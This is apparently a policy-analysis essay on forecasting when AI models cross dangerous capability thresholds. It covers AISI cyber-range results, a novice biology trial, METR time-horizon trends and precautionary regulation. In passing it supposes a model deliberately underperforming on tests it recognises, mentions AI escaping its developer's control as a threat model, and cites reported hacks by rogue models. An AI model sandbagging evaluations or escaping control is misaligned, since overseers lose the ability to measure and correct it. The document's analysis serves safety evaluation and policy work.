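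So a continuous measure can sometimes forecast an all-or-nothing event that nobody has yet seen, as the critics of emergence would hope. However, the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the sampled ones, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments also cover only the model's answer, and someone who receives a harmful answer still has to carry out the remaining steps.

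### Successive models in offensive cybersecurity

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence of how AI models' dangerous abilities have grown, because evaluators can test successive models on the same attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

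The rise was moderate in steps but looked like a breakthrough in completed attacks. Ten attempts are too few to establish one, because a model that finishes a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about one time in eighteen. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been closer to finishing than its zero completions suggest. An observer could have inferred in advance from the average of 16 steps that completion was no longer remote, but not which model would manage it, because the remaining steps may have been harder than those already done.

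A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had failed. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a new version of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what AI can do. A regulator who tests each model only when it is announced would miss such a change.

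AISI also tracks a more continuous measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes similar work by the research firm Lyptus, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

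These measures support the claim that cyber ability grows steadily, but the growth has been speeding up, so all-or-nothing scoring of whole attacks can't explain all of the recent rise. The size of the unexplained part is unclear because the two newest models succeeded on nearly all of AISI's longest tasks and the estimate for each is very uncertain. The suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

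The sharpest rise came on a harder test. Because AISI had made The Last Ones deliberately vulnerable, it spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

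His surprise is good evidence that informed people can misjudge the date even when they follow the trend closely. It is harder to say whether the models themselves changed abruptly. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen in earlier tests. But the networks in those earlier tests had a planted weakness, so models had less need to work that way.

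Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main qualifications: AISI tested the models without their safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These limit what we can infer from the result about real companies. They matter less for comparing models, unless the error helped only the newer ones.

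Once a model succeeds in every run, the success rate also can't measure further improvement, just as a rate of zero couldn't measure earlier progress, but the cost of an attack still can. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts.

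OpenAI's own test results are similarly mixed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra adapted for security work, turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Unlike the other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol was not adapted for security work, which may partly explain why the first increase is larger.

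| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 16 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| The Last Ones, completed attacks | 0 of 10 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Zero Energy, completed attacks | None (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11 of 11 finished runs (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Zero Energy, median cost of success | $429 (GPT-6 Astra) | $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
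| Linux flaws exploited | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 948 (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| ExploitGym | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) |

A model can appear to have fully or only partly acquired an ability, depending on the test. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which also tests the exploitation of known flaws, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI suspected that some ExploitBench answers had leaked into the training data and wrote a new version with 20 recent flaws. Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

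### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the important question is how much a model helps an untrained person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on this. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the procedure for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

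Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to completion. But the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, about six days sooner on average. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

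Schaeffer and colleagues described this pattern in models doing arithmetic, and here it appears in people using a model. With so few completions, the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of the completion rate, so it does not prove that AI gives no help.

We also can't assume that progress through the early stages will soon lead to completed projects. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and people in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A lack of practical skill may hold novices back however good the advice becomes. AI models had by then outperformed experts on written biology tests, so those tests were a poor guide to what novices could do in the lab.

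The trial compared two groups at one moment, so it can't show whether help from successive models has risen gradually or suddenly. To find out, researchers would have to repeat it with newer models, and the 2026 models are far more capable. Because each trial takes eight weeks, it is hard to keep up with current releases. Meanwhile, OpenAI has to decide how to treat its new models without such a measurement. It rates the biological and chemical capabilities of both GPT-6.2 models as High, the level just below the top of its scale.

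### Where developers draw the line

That scale is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy the company first published in December 2023. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar policies. Each policy lists some dangerous areas, describes levels of ability within them and commits the company to stronger precautions at higher levels. These levels are capability thresholds, and as written they resemble the bar in the hurdle analogy.

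OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the company's top level for cybersecurity. Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

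Neither condition contains a number, so evaluators have to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a target must be to count as hardened. For example, AISI said the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, but a reader who thinks a hardened network must have people defending it could reasonably disagree.

OpenAI's use of the threshold also looks more like a decision under uncertainty than the detection of a boundary. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then still in development, and it paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It concluded that the model had reached that level only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had the new ExploitBench results, and experts had watched Astra find and combine unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and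 operating system. The two dates mark changes in OpenAI's confidence, not in how dangerous Astra was, and the company deliberately acted before it was sure.

Ratings can also separate closely related models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are rated Critical for cybersecurity, but only Astra reaches High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model just above a threshold may pose nearly the same risk as one just below it.

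Still, the Critical definition refers to something that could change the scale of harm, namely attacks that need no human. Suppose that an attack takes a fixed amount of skilled work and that AI does a share a of it. One expert can then run this many attacks in the time that one used to take:

attacks per expert = 1 / (1 − a)

The expert can run 2 attacks at a = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. When the share reaches 1, the supply of skilled people no longer limits the number of attacks, and people with no expertise can launch them too. Harm could therefore rise very steeply close to full automation. But the rise starts earlier, and an evaluator can anticipate it by measuring how much human help each attack still needs.

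Most thresholds in these policies are administrative choices, placed near the region where experts expect harm to grow quickly. The policies need definite thresholds because a company either restricts access to a model or doesn't, and a legal requirement either applies or doesn't. A policy can therefore reasonably set a sharp threshold for a danger that grows gradually, and the threshold is not evidence that the danger appears suddenly.

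### Which harms fit the reply

The claim that AI does harm only once its ability crosses a threshold is least convincing for fraud. If a better model doubles the share of people who fall for a scam, losses roughly double, and there is no level of ability below which the scam is harmless. Many criminals try, each success does limited damage, and banks and police can see the losses rising. Harassment and propaganda also do more damage as their volume and quality increase.

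Cyberattacks fall in between. A well-protected network may be safe until a model can complete the whole attack, as Zero Energy was until the Astra models. But networks differ in strength, and attackers will usually get into weak ones first. Models completed the attack on The Last Ones about eight months before the one on Zero Energy. Harm across a whole economy should therefore rise more gradually than the results on any one network. The exception is a single target whose failure would be catastrophic, such as a power grid. Earlier break-ins elsewhere may give some warning, but they would not limit the damage.

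The reply applies best when a project fails unless every one of its many steps succeeds, few people attempt it, failures stay hidden, and one success could kill thousands. A biological weapon is the clearest example. An AI system escaping its developer's control may be another, since an incomplete copy of a model can't run. In these cases the first visible harm may be the disaster. Any earlier sign would have to come from measuring partial progress, as with AISI's count of steps or the stages in the novice trial, and someone would have to start measuring before the final step became possible.

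## How uncertain the crossing date stays on a smooth trend

If evaluators find the right measure of partial progress in time and it rises smoothly, a government will want to know the crossing date, when models become dangerous. Working that out requires knowing where on the scale danger begins, how far the best current model has got, and whether progress will continue at the same speed.

### Turning a score into a date

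If a measure rises in a straight line, the time left is the distance to the threshold divided by the speed:

time left = (T − L) / s

T is the score at which danger begins, L is the best current score, and s is the yearly increase. An error of E points in either T or L moves the estimated crossing date by E/s years.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. At that rate, if experts disagree about whether danger begins at 180 or 187, the crossing date is uncertain by six months.

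A seven-point disagreement is modest, given that nobody has established what any score on the index means for a particular danger. Even for ordinary work, the meaning of a high score is unclear. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

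The current level is uncertain too. In the data Epoch used in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress. Scores also shift as Epoch updates the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 150 in the September data but 152 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153 in both, so shifting the threshold by a fixed amount would not correct for the change.

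An error in the estimated rate of progress shifts the crossing date more when the threshold is farther away. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a rate of 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. At the central estimate, a threshold 31 points away would be crossed in two years, and the interval gives a range of 21 to 29 months. For a threshold a quarter as far away, the range is only two months wide.

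Faster progress reduces the error that an uncertain threshold adds to the crossing date, but this is little comfort because it also leaves less time before the crossing. If the index rose by 28 points a year, 7 points of uncertainty about the threshold would mean only three months of uncertainty about the date, but the time left would also halve.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture: the time a task takes skilled people, which AISI also uses in its cyber tests. METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works.

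METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the formula becomes:

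time left = D × log₂(T / L)

D is the doubling time, and T and L are now task lengths. Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins at 160 hours, a working month. Getting there from 27 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, which is 9 months at the November rate and 18 months with a seven-month doubling time. If the true threshold is half or twice as long, the date moves by one doubling time.

The two doubling times come from different sets of tasks. The 2025 set contained software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. According to METR (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. METR later added longer ones, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update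 adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure refers to new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so the same model might have scored higher on a set like the old one.

The human times are also inexact. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and for some tasks it relies on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which at the November rate would shift the crossing date by more than four months.

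Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with each multiple of length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubling time measured while models were progressing through the easier range would make later thresholds look closer than they are.

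A date for software is also a poor guide to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. Each factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a year at the November rate.

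### Requiring a higher success rate

A 50% success rate is only one possible standard. METR's curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply that b is about 0.8 and that the 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. METR finds that both horizons grow at very similar rates, so a model that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time should arrive about 2.5 doubling times after one that completes them 50% of the time.

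The table shows when successors to a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach each success rate on 160-hour tasks, if GPT-5's curve applies to that model.

| Success rate required | Doublings needed | Time left at 3.6 months each | Time left at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | Under 1 month | Under 1 month |
| 50% | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 80% | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
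| 99% | 10.7 | 39 months | 75 months |

The 99% row is the least reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Which row applies depends on the danger. A company that lets a model run its payments needs a very high success rate, while an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success in five. At that one-in-five rate, models may already be near the 160-hour mark. But on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying would have helped only with the rest.

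### When the trend changes

The formulas assume that progress continues at the measured speed. Before reasoning models, the best score on Epoch's index rose by only about 6 points a year. Extending that line in September 2024 would have given a score of 150 around mid-2027. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, nearly two years earlier. This calculation uses hindsight, but knowing the threshold or the score at the time more precisely would not have prevented the mistake.

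Epoch AI has since revised its account of the acceleration in a newsletter, dating the change to April 2024 and estimating rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The difference between 14 and 15 points a year hardly matters, because it moves a two-year forecast by less than two months, whereas missing the acceleration would have caused a much larger error.

In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that progress had accelerated on three measures but not on a fourth, though it had little data on the fourth from before reasoning models. The three were all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by trial and error. A regulator concerned with a skill that is hard to check might do better using the older, slower rate, but cannot be sure.

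In November 2026 the index rose above its trend again. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from a previous high of 169. Epoch's trend line, fitted to leading models released up to June, was at 168 that week and would not have reached 174 until the following April, about five months later.

Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next leading model ran from about 164.5 to 174, so the result was at the upper edge of what Epoch considered likely and doesn't by itself show that the trend has changed. The interval is nearly 10 points wide, equivalent to eight months of progress, partly because the best score rises only when a developer releases a better model, so it moves in steps even when the trend is smooth. The public frontier would have crossed any threshold between 169 and 174 on the same day.

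AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A crossing point that looked 24 months away at the earlier speed would be 12 months away at twice that speed, and 8 to 18 months away across the range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes it hard for outsiders to narrow the range.

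If the speed itself keeps rising, a straight line gives too late a date. Let s be the speed now and a the amount by which it increases each year:

T − L = s × t + ½ × a × t²

If a score is 28 points below the threshold and rises at a constant 14 points a year, it will reach the threshold in 24 months. If that rate also increases steadily by 14 points a year every year, the score will get there in about 15 months.

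A trend can change on one measure but not on another. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, broke from their earlier trend, while Epoch's index and one used by METR did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. Until someone tests that explanation, a forecaster who follows the loss could expect a different crossing date from one who follows either index.

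### How forecasters have done

In 2025 METR reported a seven-month doubling time but said it might have shortened to four months in 2024. Starting from a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, seven-month doublings give 7 hours by November 2026 and four-month doublings give 32. The reported figure was 27 hours, on harder tasks. This fell between the two projections, but a forecast based only on the long-run seven-month trend would have reached 27 hours more than a year later.

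Other forecasts were too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. At that year's doubling time of about 135 days, the faster scenario was about eight months too early.

How accurate *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, has been depends on the comparison. A commenter on tdo's thread noted in 2025 that the best score on the SWE-bench software engineering test was 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of that month. In November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that the acceleration of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. Later that month Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work.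 At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch and METR trends were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as either company's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's November rate.

These conclusions can all be correct because a test score, the speed of research and the length of a messy real task are different quantities. A forecast date may therefore be too early for one danger and too late for another.

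Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast she soon abandoned. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra, who had joined METR, expected more than 100 hours by December.

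The November figure of 27 hours looks closer to her first forecast than to her second. But her March estimate was for tasks like those in the old set, and METR used harder tasks for the November figure, so nobody can say with confidence which forecast was better.

*Now 10x/Year*, the early 2026 post also titled *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. That slowdown has not happened so far, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

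### Longer tasks are harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues mention the difficulty of measurement in the title of their November report, but the problem was already severe in February, when METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that interval alone makes the date of any later crossing uncertain by 13 months.

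The cause was a shortage of tasks the model could not do. Cotra counted only 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had no timed human completions for many of the long tasks, so it often had to guess how long those tasks would take people.

Building longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If METR timed two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 160 hours, the timing alone would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. Unless METR hired many people at once, models might well pass the new threshold before it finished the measurements.

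Cotra also doubts that length is a meaningful measure for very long tasks. Debugging one fault is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project can usually be split into pieces that people do in parallel. If AI systems could divide projects as well as people do, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any length. Models would then reach the 160-hour and 1,600-hour thresholds almost together, and the doubling formula would put the second one much too late. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

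Some abilities have no automatic score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results show current weaknesses, but experts have to judge such work case by case, which makes a precise trend harder to build. If a dangerous project depends on that kind of judgement, its crossing date will be harder to estimate than a software milestone's.

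### Preparing for the early end of the range

A forecast that is wrong by several months can still be useful. METR's 2025 estimates implied a range of 7 to 32 hours by late 2026, so a government could have used them to prepare for models that could do between one and four days of skilled work. Without a trend, it could have planned only for no change or for every possibility.

A range can also set a date for preparation. Let e be the cost of each month for which safeguards are ready before anyone needs them, and h the harm from each month for which they are late. The expected total cost is lowest if they are ready at the date r for which

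P(crossing before r) = e / (e + h)

When delay does more harm than unnecessary readiness, greater uncertainty about the crossing date is a reason to prepare sooner. If a month's delay is nine times as harmful as a month of unnecessary readiness, the safeguards should be ready by the time the chance that the crossing has already happened reaches 10%. If the crossing is equally likely at any time between 9 and 18 months from now, the safeguards should be ready in about 10 months. If the range is instead 3 to 24 months, the midpoint is the same, but they should be ready in about 5 months.

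The forecast error a regulator can tolerate depends on the time left after preparing a safeguard. If the crossing point looks 18 months away and the safeguard takes 12 months to prepare, the regulator has 6 months to spare. A 2-month error then makes no difference, but a 7-month error can leave the public unprotected. For a reporting form that takes 2 months to introduce, even a 15-month error would be tolerable.

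Many of the errors and doubts described here could move the crossing date by 5 to 13 months. A government that needs a year to prepare can therefore safely wait only while the central forecast is at least about two years away. At METR's November rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double nearly seven times in two years, so waiting is safe now only if danger begins at tasks at least about 100 times as long as those the best public model can complete half the time.

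## Which precautionary rules depend on surprise

A regulator who can predict when a danger will arrive only to within several months may want to act before anyone has proved that it is coming. The precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers and philosophers have debated since the 1980s, concerns when such early action makes sense. It has no agreed wording. Most versions require only a severe threat and incomplete knowledge, but at least one applies only when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

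### Versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It leaves open which measures to take. The principle would still apply to AI if forecasts improved, because a government that knew exactly when a model would cross a capability threshold could remain unsure how many people would misuse it or whether its safeguards would hold. If no doubt remained, the ordinary duty to prevent a known harm would apply instead.

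The Wingspread Statement of 1998 is a stronger version. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect (quoted in Steel, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*). It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe enough before releasing it. How hard this is depends on forecasts. The developer can do it easily if a reliable forecast puts the next model far below every capability threshold. But if nobody can forecast dangerous capabilities or test for them, no evidence will be good enough, and the rule becomes a ban in practice.

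Critics argue that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, since no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves, because regulation can cause harm too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known advocate of the second objection. For example, if a regulator holds back a model because criminals might use it to find flaws in hospital software, hospitals can't use it to find and repair the same flaws. A rule that forbids any activity with a plausible route to serious harm would therefore forbid both releasing the model and delaying it.

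Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk, but he finds the usual statements of it too vague. He adds two requirements: the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out, and regulators should prefer the cheapest precaution that meets this condition. A worldwide halt to AI training does badly on the first requirement when the case for it is only that catastrophe is plausible, because a halt could plausibly cause serious harm too. A few weeks of compulsory testing does much better. Neither requirement refers to unpredictability, though a good forecast can change which response is proportionate.

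The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower core for the principle in 2006. As Steel summarises it, precaution is required when four conditions hold: nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes, the precaution is sure to avoid catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. The first condition requires unpredictability, so Gardiner's core would not apply if there were a trustworthy probability that models will soon cross a threshold. But AI rules have trouble meeting the other conditions anyway. A reporting form is cheap but isn't sure to avoid catastrophe, and a worldwide halt might offer a stronger guarantee but would be enormously expensive. Steel objects that the four conditions describe only easy decisions, on which rival rules would agree.

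*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports a general view that the principle does not apply where people can make precise quantitative predictions. Early action could still be justified in those cases, but it would not be called precautionary. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight. Dislike of ambiguity applies when nobody can assign sharp probabilities, while risk-avoidance applies even when the probabilities are known exactly. The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution.

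In the earlier example, waiting had an expected loss of 5 and early rules had a loss of 10, so waiting looked better. A risk-averse government could accept those figures but give the bad outcome three times its normal weight. It would then count the loss from waiting as 15 and adopt the rules.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes between not knowing the probabilities of outcomes and not knowing all the possible outcomes. Forecasts of named capabilities help only with the first problem.

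### Warning time and response time

A government deciding whether to wait needs to compare the warning time, W, with the response time, R, which runs from the acceptance of the first reliable sign to the day effective rules are in place. Waiting is reasonable when W is very likely to exceed R and delay does little harm in the meantime:

cost of waiting = P(W < R) × H + d × R

H is the harm if the danger arrives before the rules, and d is the harm per month of delay that early rules would have prevented. Suppose again that H is 100 and that early rules do 10 units of harm. If the chance of being too late is 5%, d is 0.1 and the delay, R, is 12 months, the expected harm from waiting is 6.2 (5% of 100, plus 12 times 0.1), so waiting is better. If R is 51 months, the expected harm from waiting is 10.1 even if the chance of being too late stays at 5%, so early rules are slightly better. In reality,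 that chance would rise with the longer delay.

The philosophers Carter and Peterson quote a similar rule from a government White Paper, which recommends precaution particularly where prompt and fairly cheap action may avoid costlier damage later, or where delay may have irreversible effects.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 51 months after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the proposal had no separate duties for such models until legislators added them during the negotiations. But those duties still took 20 months to apply after the negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act as adopted let the Commission fine the models' developers only from August 2026.

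Public warnings have given much less notice. OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber capability came 25 days before the company confirmed the Critical rating. People who followed the trend in cyber tests had more notice, perhaps many months, though they could not have predicted the date.

Politicians can react quickly to a striking result. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and according to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that its cyber capabilities motivated her to support a federal safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, dates the discussion draft to June and the introduction of the resulting FRONTIER Act to July. Three months from announcement to bill is fast, but the bill was still before Congress in October. Legislators proposed the "AI Kill Switch Act" even faster, but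 they were responding to harm that had already happened, namely hacks by rogue models, according to Faegre Drinker's September *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

A legislature can shorten R by passing a rule early and leaving it dormant until a trigger is met. Suppose a safeguard takes 30 months: 24 to draft the law, pass it and hire staff, and 6 to confirm that a model has met the trigger and make its developer comply. With 9 months' warning, a government that starts from nothing is 21 months late. If it had done the first 24 months of work in advance, only 6 months of work would remain, and it would have 3 months to spare.

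The EU AI Act already works partly this way. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model itself, which applies these duties to a new model without a new law.

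Compute is easy to measure, and using it as a trigger doesn't require anyone to forecast or detect a capability, but it is a rough proxy for danger. Caputo warns that reasoning models gain ability from computation that a training threshold may not capture. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework whose compute threshold is also 10^25 operations. The company acknowledged that training a dangerous model may come to need less computation, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. Such a threshold would track danger more closely, but only if tests could detect the capability.

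### Unpredicted and undetected capabilities

The metric debate is about unpredicted capabilities, which nobody foresaw before the model existed. Most of the rules that apply just before release instead address undetected capabilities, which a finished model has but nobody has found.

Evaluators can fail to predict an ability without failing to detect it, and vice versa. Astra's success on the Zero Energy network surprised AISI, but AISI's test detected it. A developer might also correctly forecast that its next model will be able to plan an attack, but miss the ability in testing because no one finds the prompt that brings it out. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. They also describe a user who discovered, years after GPT-3's release, that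 one odd string of letters made it malfunction.

Forecasts can show how much testing a model needs, though they cannot replace the tests. Suppose a test finds a dangerous capability 80% of the time when the model has it, and never raises a false alarm. If a forecast gives the next model a 5% chance of having the capability, a test that finds nothing reduces that to about 1%. If the forecast chance is 60%, the same result leaves a 23% chance, which few regulators would accept. Three such results would bring it down to about 1%, provided the tests' mistakes were independent, which they would not be if the model recognised each test and deliberately did badly.

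A reliable forecast can also expose a bad test. If every trend suggests that a model should solve half of a set of problems and it solves none, the evaluators have a reason to test it again before they believe the result.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares six kinds of rule. "Mainly" means the rule would lose most of its justification without that reason. The control column covers misuse of a released model and the model's spread by copying or theft.

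| Rule | Sharpness | Unpredictability | Undetected capability | Control and spread | What reliable forecasting would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or compute cap | Partly | Mainly | Partly | Partly | Limit it to the riskiest training runs and show how long it must last |
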